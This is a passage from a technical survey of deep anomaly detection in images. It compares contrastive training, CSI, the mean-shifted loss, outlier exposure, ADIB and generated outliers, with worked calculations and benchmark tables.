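The agreement term falls as the two copies become more similar, so the network learns to ignore cropping and colour changes. The spread term falls as copy $i$ moves away from the copies of other photographs. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call these effects alignment and uniformity. They proved that with a very large number of other images, the spread term is smallest when the features cover the unit sphere evenly, provided some network can produce such features. A finite collection of images can't achieve both perfectly, because perfect alignment reduces all the copies of an image to one point, and a finite number of points can't cover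 the sphere.

With 64 images in a batch and $\tau = 0.25$, a constant output makes every cosine 1 and gives a loss of log 127 ≈ 4.84. If copies of the same image have identical features and those of different images are at right angles, the loss is about 1.20.

### How many of the separated pairs share a class?

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, argued that this loss suits data with many classes but causes problems when there is only one. Because the loss doesn't use labels, it pushes apart two photographs of the same species just as it does a beetle and a moth, which researchers call class collision. If all the normal images belong to one class, this happens to every pair of different images, so training pushes apart the images that the center loss would pull together.

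Suppose the normal data has $K$ equally common classes and the images in a batch are drawn independently. Whatever class one image belongs to, a second image belongs to the same class with probability $1/K$.

| Equal classes in the normal data | Share of separated pairs from the same class | Expected same-class images among the 63 others in a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.3 |
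| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 |

Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, make the same argument and add that collisions are most harmful when the normal images are nearly identical, as in factory inspection. To avoid this, they pull all the normal images in a batch together and push them away only from artificial outliers, such as rotated copies. This brings back the assumption that all normal images belong together.

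The count of colliding pairs ignores, among other things, that real classes are rarely equal in size. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) examines this imbalance for contrastive training in general. If class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the images, the chance of a collision is $\sum_k p_k^2$. Suppose half of an archive's images show one common beetle and the rest are split equally among 999 other species. About 25% of pairs then collide, compared with 0.1% if all 1,000 species were equally common.

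The push between two copies is proportional to $\exp(\cos/\tau)$, so the most similar pairs are pushed hardest. If photographs of the same species have a cosine of 0.8 and photographs of different species 0.2, then at $\tau = 0.25$ each same-species pair receives about 11 times the push of a different-species pair. With ten species, same-species pairs are 10% of the total but receive about 55% of the push. With a thousand species, they still receive only about 1%, so the argument is stronger when there are many species.

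Images that share a class label can also differ a lot or very little. Separating a duck from an owl may do no harm, even if both are labelled "bird", and may preserve distinctions that a detector can use. But two photographs of the same machine part differ only in noise, and enlarging that difference is unlikely to help.

Sohn and colleagues also object to the even spread itself, because if normal features covered the whole sphere, every anomaly would have a normal image nearby. This doesn't depend on the number of classes, so taken literally it would rule out contrastive training for a thousand species too. An even spread does have a known benefit. According to *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025), maximising uniformity is equivalent to minimising the usual classification loss under certain conditions, including that images vary little within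 a class compared with the distances between class centers. But a detector also needs empty space between the recorded species, which a classifier doesn't need in order to tell them apart.

Five thousand points that would nearly fill a circle leave large gaps on a sphere in 2,048 dimensions. If the points are random, the closest one to a new random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with it, so the two are nearly at right angles. An anomaly can therefore be far from every normal image even when the normal images are evenly spread. Detection then depends on whether new normal images land close to old ones, which the agreement term encourages.

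Experiments with one normal class also count against the strong form of the argument. When Sohn and colleagues trained networks from scratch on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, the contrastive loss gave an average AUROC of 89.0%. Deep SVDD, whose loss is built for a single class, had reached 64.8%. The networks and scoring rules differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone, but a collision rate of 100% did not prevent good detection. Sohn and colleagues raised the score to about 92.5% by adding rotated copies to the training data as separate images, so that the original images would occupy only part of the sphere. They also recommended moderate batch sizes, contrary to the usual advice for contrastive training.

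### CSI and its rotated copies

*CSI* ("contrasting shifted instances"; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), the strongest of that year's methods trained from scratch, made fuller use of rotation. It started from SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive training whose designers had left rotation out of their image alterations because it sometimes made the features worse for classification. CSI turns every image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the four versions as different images. The network therefore pushes an upright beetle away from the same beetle upside down, as well as from other beetles. A small additional classifier learns to predict the angle of each version.

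Scores depended heavily on how the loss treated rotation. Plain SimCLR averaged 87.9% on CIFAR-10 with one normal class. When Tack and colleagues trained the model to match rotated copies to the original, the score fell to 76.5%. Pushing the copies away from the original raised it to 91.6%, and adding the angle classifier raised it further to 94.3%. The classifier alone scored 88.6%.

CSI's basic score multiplies a new image's cosine similarity to its nearest training image by the length of the new image's feature vector, and here a high score means normal. Length was uninformative in the ImageNet features of the previous section, but Tack and colleagues found it useful after contrastive training and suggest that the loss tends to lengthen the vectors of normal images. The full score repeats the calculation at all four angles, adds the angle classifier's output and averages over random alterations.

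CSI uses rotated copies as stand-ins for anomalies, so in addition to what the contrastive loss assumes, it assumes that rotating a normal image produces an abnormal one. This is reasonable for photographs of trucks and horses but fails for textures, which look much the same at any angle. When Tack and colleagues used a texture dataset as the normal data, using rotated copies lowered the score below that of plain SimCLR, while using copies with added random noise raised it above. A species service would have a similar problem with beetles photographed from above.

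CSI also worked on data with several unlabelled classes. With all of CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, it scored 89.2%, compared with 79.0% for rotation prediction alone.

### Rotation prediction from pre-trained features

When Reiss and Hoshen started CSI from ImageNet features instead of training it from scratch, its CIFAR-10 score fell from 94.3% to 89.5%. Reiss and colleagues had already found a similar drop, from 90.1% to 86.6%, for a detector that relies on predicting rotations and shifts.

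Such a detector trains a network to recognise how a normal image has been rotated or shifted. It then applies the same changes to each new image and flags those on which the network does poorly. This works only if the network succeeds on normal images and fails on anomalies. A network trained from scratch predicted the rotation correctly for 94.0% of normal images and 51.6% of anomalies. With pre-trained features, the figures were 92.3% and 61.3%. The pre-trained network was better at predicting the rotation of unfamiliar objects, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 42 points to 31.

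Reiss and colleagues illustrate the cause with deer as the normal class and horses as the anomalies. A network trained only on deer may use their antlers to determine which way is up, which doesn't work for horses. A network with broader training can use the sky, which works for both, so its features are worse for detecting anomalies even though they are better in general.

Reiss and Hoshen give the same explanation for CSI, which includes an angle classifier. This explanation is probably incomplete, because CSI also contains a contrastive loss, which damages pre-trained features by itself.

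### Normal images start in a narrow cone

When Reiss and Hoshen fine-tuned an ImageNet network with the standard contrastive loss, detection got worse within a few epochs (passes through the training data). The share of colliding pairs can't explain this, because it was also 100% in the experiments that trained networks from scratch, and those produced useful features.

The difference is that an ImageNet network starts with images of one kind already close together. Their feature vectors point in similar directions and form a narrow cone around their average, leaving most of the sphere empty. The quickest way to lower the loss is then to spread the images out, which destroys the arrangement that made the features useful.

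A made-up case shows how lopsided the incentive can be. Take the batch of 64 images and $\tau = 0.25$ again. Suppose that any two different images have a cosine of 0.90 and two copies of the same image 0.95. The loss is

$$\log\left(1 + 126\, e^{(0.90 - 0.95)/0.25}\right) \approx 4.65 .$$

Making the copies agree perfectly would lower the loss only to 4.45. Moving different images to right angles to each other, with no improvement in agreement, would lower it to 1.34, a reduction about 17 times as large.

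Measurements that Reiss and Hoshen first released in 2021 and published in 2023 fit this account. With CIFAR-10 airplanes as the normal class, training brought the average cosine between different training images closer to zero but did not raise the average cosine between an image and its altered copy. Changing the temperature did not prevent the collapse. The AUROC, averaged over all ten classes, also fell quickly.

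Their measure of spread can't distinguish an even spread from some uneven ones. Wang and Isola point out that any set of unit vectors whose average is zero minimises the average inner product between pairs. If half the images were at one pole of the sphere and half at the other, the average inner product would be about zero, even though the images would not be evenly spread. The measurements therefore show that the images left their cone, but not how they were arranged afterwards.

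### Measuring angles from the center

Reiss and Hoshen's solution keeps the contrastive loss but measures its angles from the middle of the normal data. Let $u_i = z_i / \lVert z_i \rVert$ be the feature vector of copy $i$ at unit length, and let $c$ be the average of the unit-length frozen features of the normal images. Replacing each $z_i$ in the contrastive loss with $u_i - c$ gives the mean-shifted contrastive loss:

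$$L_{\text{msc}}(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i - c,\, u_j - c)/\tau)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(\cos(u_i - c,\, u_m - c)/\tau)} .$$

For example, two unit vectors at plus and minus 10 degrees, (0.985, 0.174) and (0.985, −0.174), have a cosine of cos 20° ≈ 0.94, so the standard loss would push them apart. Subtracting their average, (0.985, 0), leaves (0, 0.174) and (0, −0.174), which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. The loss can't push them any farther apart, even though the original vectors haven't moved on the sphere.

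The same calculation works for the larger batch. If different images have a cosine of 0.90, then $\lVert c \rVert^2 \approx 0.90$ and $u_i \cdot c \approx 0.90$ for each image. For two different images,

$$(u_i - c)\cdot(u_m - c) = u_i \cdot u_m - u_i \cdot c - u_m \cdot c + \lVert c \rVert^2 \approx 0.90 - 0.90 - 0.90 + 0.90 = 0 .$$

For two copies of one image, the dot product of the shifted vectors is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.90 = 0.05. Each shifted vector has a squared length of 1 − 1.80 + 0.90 = 0.10, so the cosine between the two is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5.

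| Angles measured from | Cosine between different images | Cosine between copies | Loss | Loss if copies agreed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.65 | 4.45 |
| The center of the normal data | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.89 | 1.20 |

Different images already lie at right angles on average, so the main way to lower the loss is to bring copies of the same image into closer agreement. The shift has also magnified the disagreement between copies, which seemed negligible when measured from the origin.

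Images can spread out around $c$ without moving away from it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to $c$, and images can spread over these directions while staying about the same distance from $c$. After training with CIFAR-10 birds as the normal class, Reiss and Hoshen plotted the angles between test images and the center. The angles for normal images and anomalies overlapped heavily under the standard loss and much less under the mean-shifted one.

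The shifted features have an average of zero by construction, however they are arranged. If the records held a tight group of beetles and a tight group of moths, the two groups would lie on opposite sides of $c$, so the shifted features would be far from evenly spread. But unlike the center loss, the mean-shifted loss would not push the two groups together. In Reiss and Hoshen's test with nine normal classes, the mean-shifted loss did better than both center losses.

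The method needs good initial features, because they determine $c$. Reiss and Hoshen found that without pre-training, when $c$ is essentially random, the mean-shifted loss is no better than the standard one. With pre-training, the method still collapses eventually, though much more slowly than PANDA, and they stop training after 25 epochs.

### Results with one normal class

Reiss and Hoshen score an image by its angles, again measured from the origin, to the two nearest normal images. On CIFAR-10 with one normal class, the mean-shifted loss scored 97.2%, and combining it with the angular center loss gave 97.5%. The fair baseline is frozen features at unit length, which scored 95.8%. Compared with that baseline, the mean-shifted loss removed a third of the remaining error, and the combination about 40%. The angular center loss pulls images together while the mean-shifted loss pushes them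 apart, so the gain from combining them suggests that each corrects something the other misses.

Their comparison with CSI and PANDA covers large and small datasets. All figures are average AUROC in percent, and the number after each method's name is the depth of its ResNet.

| Normal data | CSI (18) | Mean-shifted (18) | PANDA (152) | Mean-shifted (152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
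| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 88.1 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 images | 81.3 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 89.6 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 narrow classes | 90.1 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 86.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| DIOR (aerial photographs) | 78.5 | 97.5 | 94.3 | 97.7 |
| MVTec (industrial products) | 63.6 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.2 |

On the full CIFAR-10 classes, the mean-shifted loss beat CSI by only half a point with a network of the same size. Most of its lead there came from using a larger network, which did not help CSI. Pre-training mattered far more when images were scarce. With 200 images per class, CSI lost 13 points, while the mean-shifted loss with the large network lost less than one. CSI's low score on DIOR is probably also due to its use of rotation, since aerial photographs have no natural upright direction.

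The mean-shifted loss improved on PANDA by 2.3 points on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 and by 0.5 points on the narrow ones. This fits the idea that pushing images apart helps most when a class is varied, though the narrow classes also left less room for improvement. A test of the scoring rule also fits this idea, as it did for PANDA. When Reiss and Hoshen summarised each CIFAR-10 class by a single average feature, the mean-shifted loss scored 94.2%. It scored 96.1% with ten averages per class and 97.2% with all the training images.

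The loss also worked with every type of network that Reiss and Hoshen tried, including the DenseNet on which PANDA had collapsed.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Frozen, original length | PANDA | Mean-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| EfficientNet | 89.3 | 95.3 | 97.0 |
| DenseNet | 85.6 | 82.4 | 95.7 |
| ViT | 95.7 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

For the ResNet, scaling to unit length accounts for 3.3 of the 4.7 points gained. Reiss and Hoshen give no scaled baseline for the other three networks, so training's contribution there is unknown.

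The gains were smallest where anomalies differ only slightly from normal images. On MVTec, the mean-shifted loss improved on frozen features by 0.7 points. Wang, Tamhane and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty with videos of children's eardrums in *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection*. After training with the mean-shifted and angular center losses, the features of healthy and diseased eardrums were still close together. Infection often changes the colour of the eardrum, so they made copies of healthy images with altered colours and added a loss term that pushes these copies away from the center. The resulting detector reached an AUROC of 88.0% per patient, but designing it required knowing in advance what the anomalies would look like.

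## What does training against stand-in outliers assume?

The recoloured eardrum images were artificial anomalies that resembled one kind of disease. Outlier exposure extends this idea to a general collection of images that are presumably not normal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and found that it helped detectors recognise kinds of anomaly that were absent from the training data.

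Training against stand-in outliers assumes that whatever distinguishes normal images from the stand-ins also distinguishes normal images from real anomalies. It doesn't require any particular number of normal classes.

### Outlier exposure as classification

In its general form, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* sets out, outlier exposure adds a second term to whatever loss the detector already has. For a classifier with labelled classes, the extra term rewards equal probabilities for all classes when the input is an outlier. Without labels, the simplest version is ordinary binary classification. Reiss and colleagues add one linear layer, with weights $w$, to a pre-trained network $f$ and minimise

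$$L_{\text{OE}} = -\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{normal}} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(w \cdot f(x))\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{stand-ins}} \log \sigma(w \cdot f(x)) ,$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ converts any number into a probability, here the probability that the image is an outlier. A normal image with $w \cdot f(x) = -3$ adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with $w \cdot f(x) = 3$ adds about 3.05. Training adjusts $w$ and $f$ together. Afterwards $w \cdot f(x)$ is itself the anomaly score, which Reiss and colleagues found slightly better than nearest neighbours in this setting.

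A constant output is a poor solution. With equal numbers of normal images and stand-ins, the best constant output gives every image a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per image, while a network that separates the two groups can bring the loss close to zero. But the loss depends only on separating these groups, so it does not encourage preserving other differences, such as the difference between a beetle and a moth.

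### Where the boundary leaves real anomalies

The four photographs from the first section show the problem. The records hold two beetles, at (4, 3) and (3, 4), and two moths, at (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). Suppose the stand-ins are web pictures of cars, kitchens and streets, with features (0, −5), (3, −4) and (−3, −4). The records and the stand-ins are each symmetric about the vertical axis, so the best dividing line is the horizontal axis, and $w$ points straight down. With $w = (0, -1)$, the scores are as follows.

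| Photograph | Features | Classifier score | Distance to nearest normal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a recorded species | (4, 4) | −4 | 1.00 |
| Q, an unrecorded species | (0, 5) | −5 | 3.16 |
| Street scene from the stand-ins | (0, −5) | 5 | 8.94 |

The classifier separates its training data perfectly, yet it rates Q as more normal than any photograph in the records. Nearest-neighbour scoring on the same features would have flagged Q. Switching back to nearest-neighbour scoring after training may not help, because the network can bring its loss close to zero while discarding the first entry of every feature vector. An unrecorded species at (0, 4), which is 3 units from its nearest neighbour before training, would then have the same features as a recorded species.

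Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) describe this in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* as the usual intuition against plain classifiers. One remedy is to enclose the normal images in a compact region. Their hypersphere classifier uses a loss of $\lVert f(x) \rVert^2$ for a normal image and $-\log(1 - e^{-\lVert f(x) \rVert^2})$ for an outlier, so normal features move toward the origin and outlier features move away. Without outliers, this is the center loss with $c = 0$, and the problem of a single center returns. Q lies between the beetles and the moths, closer to the middle of the records than any recorded photograph is.

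### More normal classes, fewer suitable stand-ins

When birds are the only normal class in CIFAR-10, a random picture from the web has a fair chance of resembling one of the nine anomalous classes. If birds are instead the anomaly and the other nine classes are normal, the detector has to reject birds while accepting cats, frogs and aeroplanes. The most useful training outliers would then fall in the gap between the normal classes, but few random pictures will.

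A varied archive also makes it harder to keep normal content out of the stand-in set. If the set covers 2,000 kinds of content in equal amounts, a single normal class can make up at most 0.05% of it, but a thousand normal classes can make up half. Training then pushes the network to both accept and reject the same kind of picture. Removing the overlap requires knowing which classes are normal, and an unlabelled archive doesn't include those labels.

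Experiments by Liznerski and colleagues support part of this argument. When they held out one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and from a set of 30 ImageNet classes, they needed more outliers for good results than with a single normal class, and scores were slightly lower even with the full stand-in set. Classification still worked and was the best of the methods they compared.

### PANDA with and without outliers

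Reiss and colleagues tested outlier exposure on five datasets, treating one class at a time as normal. Their stand-ins were the first 48,000 pictures of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of very small colour pictures from the web. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from this collection, so the researchers removed any pictures in those two datasets from the stand-ins. All figures are average AUROC in percent.

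| Dataset | Frozen features | PANDA | PANDA with outlier exposure | Change from PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 98.9 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 94.1 | 94.1 | 97.3 | +3.2 |
| DIOR | 93.0 | 94.3 | 95.9 | +1.6 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 | −2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.8 | −3.8 |

Outlier exposure removed about 70% of PANDA's remaining error on CIFAR-10, but on the last two datasets it produced a worse detector than the unchanged network.

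Reiss and colleagues attribute the drop in score on Fashion-MNIST to colour. The normal and anomalous images are all grey, while the stand-ins are in colour. The network can therefore separate its training data by colour alone, but it would then accept every anomaly as normal. They attribute the drop on Cats vs Dogs to a similar mismatch but don't identify a shortcut. Sharpness is a plausible one, since the cat and dog photographs have much higher resolution than the stand-ins. However, a general mismatch in appearance can't be the full explanation, because the score rose on DIOR, whose aerial photographs also look unlike Tiny Images.

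Liznerski and colleagues removed the colour shortcut by using greyscale CIFAR-100 pictures as stand-in outliers for Fashion-MNIST. Their classifier scored 86.4% with these outliers, and Deep SVDD scored 86.3% without any. The stand-ins no longer did visible harm, but the network learned almost nothing about clothing from them. Liznerski and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so their scores cannot be compared with PANDA's.

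### Limiting drift from the pre-trained weights

A network that learns a shortcut may also lose features that it would have needed for real anomalies. Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore combine outlier exposure with a penalty on any movement away from the pre-trained weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the list of all weights before fine-tuning and $\theta$ the current list. Their method, ADIB (anomaly detection with an inductive bias), minimises

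$$L_{\text{ADIB}} = L_{\text{OE}} + \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.01,$$

with $L_{\text{OE}}$ averaged over each training batch. Squaring makes large changes disproportionately expensive. Moving one weight by 1 costs 0.01, while moving a hundred weights by 0.01 each costs only 0.0001.

PANDA's penalty, by contrast, protects each weight according to its importance for classifying ImageNet. Deecke and colleagues see no reason to preserve that ability, since nobody will use the network for ImageNet again. They argue that protecting it uses capacity the detector needs. They also tried a stricter method, ADRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small linear correction in each layer.

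To compare these options, they held out each class in turn and treated the other nine as normal. The table gives average precision in percent. A random ranking would score about 10%. STL-10 is much like CIFAR-10 but has larger pictures.

| Starting weights | Limit on drift | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 60.3 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet | None | 64.9 | 38.6 |
| ImageNet | Penalty weighted by importance for ImageNet | 66.4 | 39.7 |
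| ImageNet | Original weights frozen, corrections added (ADRA) | 72.9 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet | Equal penalty on all weights (ADIB) | 74.6 | 49.5 |

Starting from ImageNet weights added less than 5 points on CIFAR-10, and a penalty that kept the network close to those weights added nearly 10 more. Without the penalty, fine-tuning apparently lost much of the benefit of pre-training.

A more controlled experiment used photographs of a robot arm holding an object. The normal object was a red cone, and the anomalies differed from it in colour, shape or size. The stand-in outliers were the dataset's remaining photographs, which included white, green and brown objects. All detectors started from the same ImageNet weights.

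| Training | Blue instead of red | Cube instead of cone | Large instead of small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss, no outliers | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Center loss with outliers | 100.0 | 58.1 | 17.7 |
| ADIB | 100.0 | 98.6 | 88.1 |

These are AUROC values in percent, and those below 50 are worse than chance. Training on outliers in other colours was enough for the detector to flag blue as abnormal, although the training data contained no blue, but it still accepted large cones as normal. It detected most of the large cones when the penalty was added and a plain classifier replaced the center loss.

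The penalty also helped with rare normal classes. Deecke and colleagues trained detectors on ships and a shrinking number of trucks, treating both as normal. As trucks became scarcer, a center-based detector without the penalty lost the ability to recognise them as normal much sooner than ADIB did. The penalty could therefore prevent many false alarms in a species archive, where some species have far fewer photographs than others.

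ADIB's performance still depends on the choice of stand-in outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the stand-in set, it scored 99.1% on CIFAR-10 with one normal class and 95.1% with nine. When Deecke and colleagues used photographs of house numbers instead, the one-class score fell to 79.8%, below the 92.5% that frozen features from a larger network reach without any outliers. The penalty reduced the drop, since a hypersphere classifier without it fell from 96.3% to 70.2%, but it could not make up for the lack of information about animals and vehicles in photographs of house numbers.

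Deecke and colleagues chose CIFAR-100 partly because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that collection and discouraged further use. Liznerski and colleagues used Tiny Images to match earlier experiments, but note that it contained offensive labels. Many of the best-known outlier-exposure results also rely on it as their stand-in set.

### Outliers generated from the normal images

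Even a suitable set of web pictures may be too easy to separate from the normal images. A detector trained to separate wolves from random photographs can learn to reject cars without learning to reject foxes. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022) address such near-distribution anomalies, which closely resemble the normal data, by generating outliers from the normal images.

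Mirzae and colleagues generate stand-in outliers with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into pictures by practicing removing noise added to real images. They train it on the normal images and stop before it can reproduce them accurately, so its pictures look realistic but differ from the normal class in small ways. They then fine-tune a vision transformer, with its first six layers frozen, to classify images as normal or generated. At test time they discard the classifier and score each image by its squared distances to the nearest normal images in the fine-tuned transformer's feature space.

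For the hardest test, Mirzae and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 class as normal and used as anomalies whichever CIFAR-100 class each detector handled worst. When cats were the normal class, the anomalies were often foxes or wolves. Their method raised the average AUROC from 65.5% for frozen features to 90.0%. PANDA scored 76.8% and ADIB 60.7%, so their success with ordinary outliers had not carried over to close ones. Each detector was tested on different anomalies in this design. When the researchers used a separate classifier to choose the same anomalies for every detector, their method scored 92.8% and PANDA 83.2%.

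Training against generated outliers scored 88.7% at distinguishing aircraft models and 90.8% at distinguishing car models. The next best method scored 84.0% on aircraft and 87.6% on cars.

The gain on the standard CIFAR-10 test is harder to judge. Mirzae and colleagues report 99.1%, compared with 91.0% for frozen features from the same network and 94.1% for the mean-shifted loss with a vision transformer. But Reiss and Hoshen had obtained 98.6% using the mean-shifted loss with their own vision transformer, which reduces the lead from 5 points to 0.5. Part of the gain over frozen features may also arise because the baseline did not scale features to unit length. When Mirzae and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet on generated outliers, its score rose from 92.5% to 95.3%, slightly below the 95.8% that scaling alone had given.

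The choice of generator made a large difference. The next table compares the diffusion model with six other generators, including several generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that trains a generator against a classifier. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Normal data | Frozen features | Outliers from six other generators | Outliers from the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
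| CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 93.8 to 97.8 | 99.1 |
| White blood cells | 83.1 | 75.2 to 85.3 | 91.2 |
| Weather scenes | 86.5 | 69.6 to 85.3 | 97.0 |
| MVTec | 82.5 | 68.8 to 80.5 | 86.4 |

On weather scenes and MVTec, the detector performed worse with each of the six alternatives than with frozen features. Mirzae and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures contained artefacts or lacked variety. An artefact is a shortcut, like colour in Fashion-MNIST, because a detector can learn to spot it without learning anything about blood cells or clouds.

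When the diffusion model stops training also matters. Mirzae and colleagues decide this using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones. They estimate the FID of a fully trained model and stop training when the FID falls to about five times that value. For CIFAR-10, a fully trained model reaches about 8, so they stop at about 40.

| FID of the generated outliers | CIFAR-10, other nine classes as anomalies | CIFAR-10, closest CIFAR-100 class as anomaly |
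|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | 96.8 | 82.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7 | 87.1 |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1 | 90.0 |
| Below 20 | 92.6 | 68.2 |

Mirzae and colleagues consider the method robust for reasonable settings, with scores differing by at most about 2 points. Scores on the near-distribution test vary by more than that, and training the generator for too long removes nearly all the benefit, because many generated pictures are then effectively normal and the classifier learns to reject images it should accept. Varying the number of neighbours from 1 to 50 changed scores by less than half a point.

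Generating outliers removes the need for an external collection, but the method still assumes that real anomalies will resemble the mistakes of a half-trained generator. The reported tests use one normal class at a time. If trained on an archive of many species, the generator might produce images that mix recorded species, which could usefully stand in for unrecorded ones. It might also reproduce common species well and rare ones badly, and the classifier would then learn to reject photographs that resemble the rare species.

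### What a narrow set of outliers does to other anomalies

Outlier training helps detect some anomalies and harms the detection of others, which an average AUROC can hide. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured the effect separately for each kind of anomaly. They trained one detector on normal data alone and another on the same data plus a single class of known anomalies. They then compared the detectors' recall (the share of anomalies flagged) at the same false-alarm rate.

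With tops from Fashion-MNIST as the normal class and shirts as the training outliers, recall rose for shirts and similar items such as pullovers, but stayed the same or fell sharply for dissimilar items such as boots. Replacing the shirts with sneakers raised recall to at least 80% for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, with little change elsewhere. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern with six detectors and three datasets, including one of radio signals. In one test on the radio signals, recall rose from almost zero to over 93% for the training outliers, but fell by more than 50 points for two other kinds of misuse.

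Outliers that resembled the normal data caused most of the harm. The network has to change its features considerably to separate shirts from tops, and the changed features are suited to shirts. Combining shirts and sneakers helped with most classes, but recall for trousers, which resemble neither, dropped with all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried.

This seems to conflict with the results of Mirzae and colleagues, who deliberately used outliers close to the normal data and improved detection of both near and distant anomalies. The results probably differ because shirts differ from tops in one consistent way, while a half-trained generator makes many kinds of mistake. Mirzae and colleagues also started from pre-trained features and kept nearest-neighbour scoring, so an image far from all the normal ones could still receive a high score.

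A service would find it hard to check for this kind of harm. Ye and colleagues derived a bound on the number of test images needed to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors. If anomalies make up 1% of the test images instead of 10%, the required number grows roughly a hundredfold. The check also doesn't cover kinds of anomaly missing from the test set.

### How few outliers are enough?

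Liznerski and colleagues found that a detector doesn't need an enormous number of stand-in outliers, so the stand-ins don't have to represent everything that is not normal. A standard classifier with no pre-training, trained with the full stand-in set, averaged 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes, with one class normal at a time. CSI, the best earlier method on this test, had scored 91.6%, and the classifier beat it with about 256 random outliers.

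They also tried stand-in sets with very little variety. For example, a classifier trained to separate cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars, even though the test included no beavers. This is strong evidence against using the two-dimensional sketch as a guide to natural images, because a flat boundary should have failed with only a few outliers on one side of the normal data. The sketch was a better guide to simple greyscale pictures of digits and clothing, where the plain classifier needed many outliers and the hypersphere classifier worked with one.

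The compact region also helped on natural images when there were very few outliers. The plain classifier overtook the hypersphere classifier at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet. With a single outlier, the score depended on which image was used. For ten ImageNet classes, the hypersphere classifier scored 79.3% with the best image, and the plain classifier scored 26.3% with the worst. Liznerski and colleagues found these images by searching for the highest and lowest test scores, which requires anomalies to test on.

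These results show that the number of outliers matters little, provided they are of a suitable kind. The stand-ins for the ImageNet tests came from other categories of the same large collection, so they resembled the anomalies both in the objects they showed and in how they were photographed. When Liznerski and colleagues tried ImageNet outliers on factory products, adding more of them had almost no effect. A test closer to the species service treated each of 200 bird species as normal in turn. Outliers raised the score from 59.0% for Deep SVDD to 84.1% for the classifier, but many unfamiliar birds still went undetected.

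Pre-training improved detection on the birds more than training against outliers had. Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, without showing it any normal images or outliers. They compared each photograph with two phrases, one naming the normal class and the other reading "a photo of something". This method scored 97.1% on the birds, and fine-tuning against outliers raised the score only to 97.5%. Fine-tuning helped more on textures, where the score rose from 90.2% to 94.6%, and on handwritten digits, where it rose from 59.0% to 96.0%. Comparing images with phrases requires the name of the normal class, which an unsorted archive doesn't provide.

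## Can clusters stand in for missing class labels?

Pseudo-label methods use clusters of similar normal images in place of the class labels that an unsorted archive lacks. They need a reasonable number of clusters, and the clusters must roughly match the semantic classes.

### Why class labels help

Labels help most with anomalies that resemble the normal data. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) analyses this with a graph whose points are altered copies of the normal images. Without labels, two points have a strong link if they are likely to be copies of the same photograph. Labels add links between all images of a class, so each class becomes a tightly connected group. Where an anomaly lands in feature space depends on its links to the normal images. If the normal data consists of Ragdoll and Sphynx cats, a Scottish Fold has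 strong links to both breeds, and without labels its features mix with theirs. A dog has few links to any cat, so its features are separate from theirs even without labels.

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, class labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0% when the anomalies came from CIFAR-10. When the anomalies were photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was almost 100% with or without labels. Du and colleagues trained the final classifier on some of the anomalies, so these scores are higher than one could expect from a real service. When they trained it on unrelated pictures instead, labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points.

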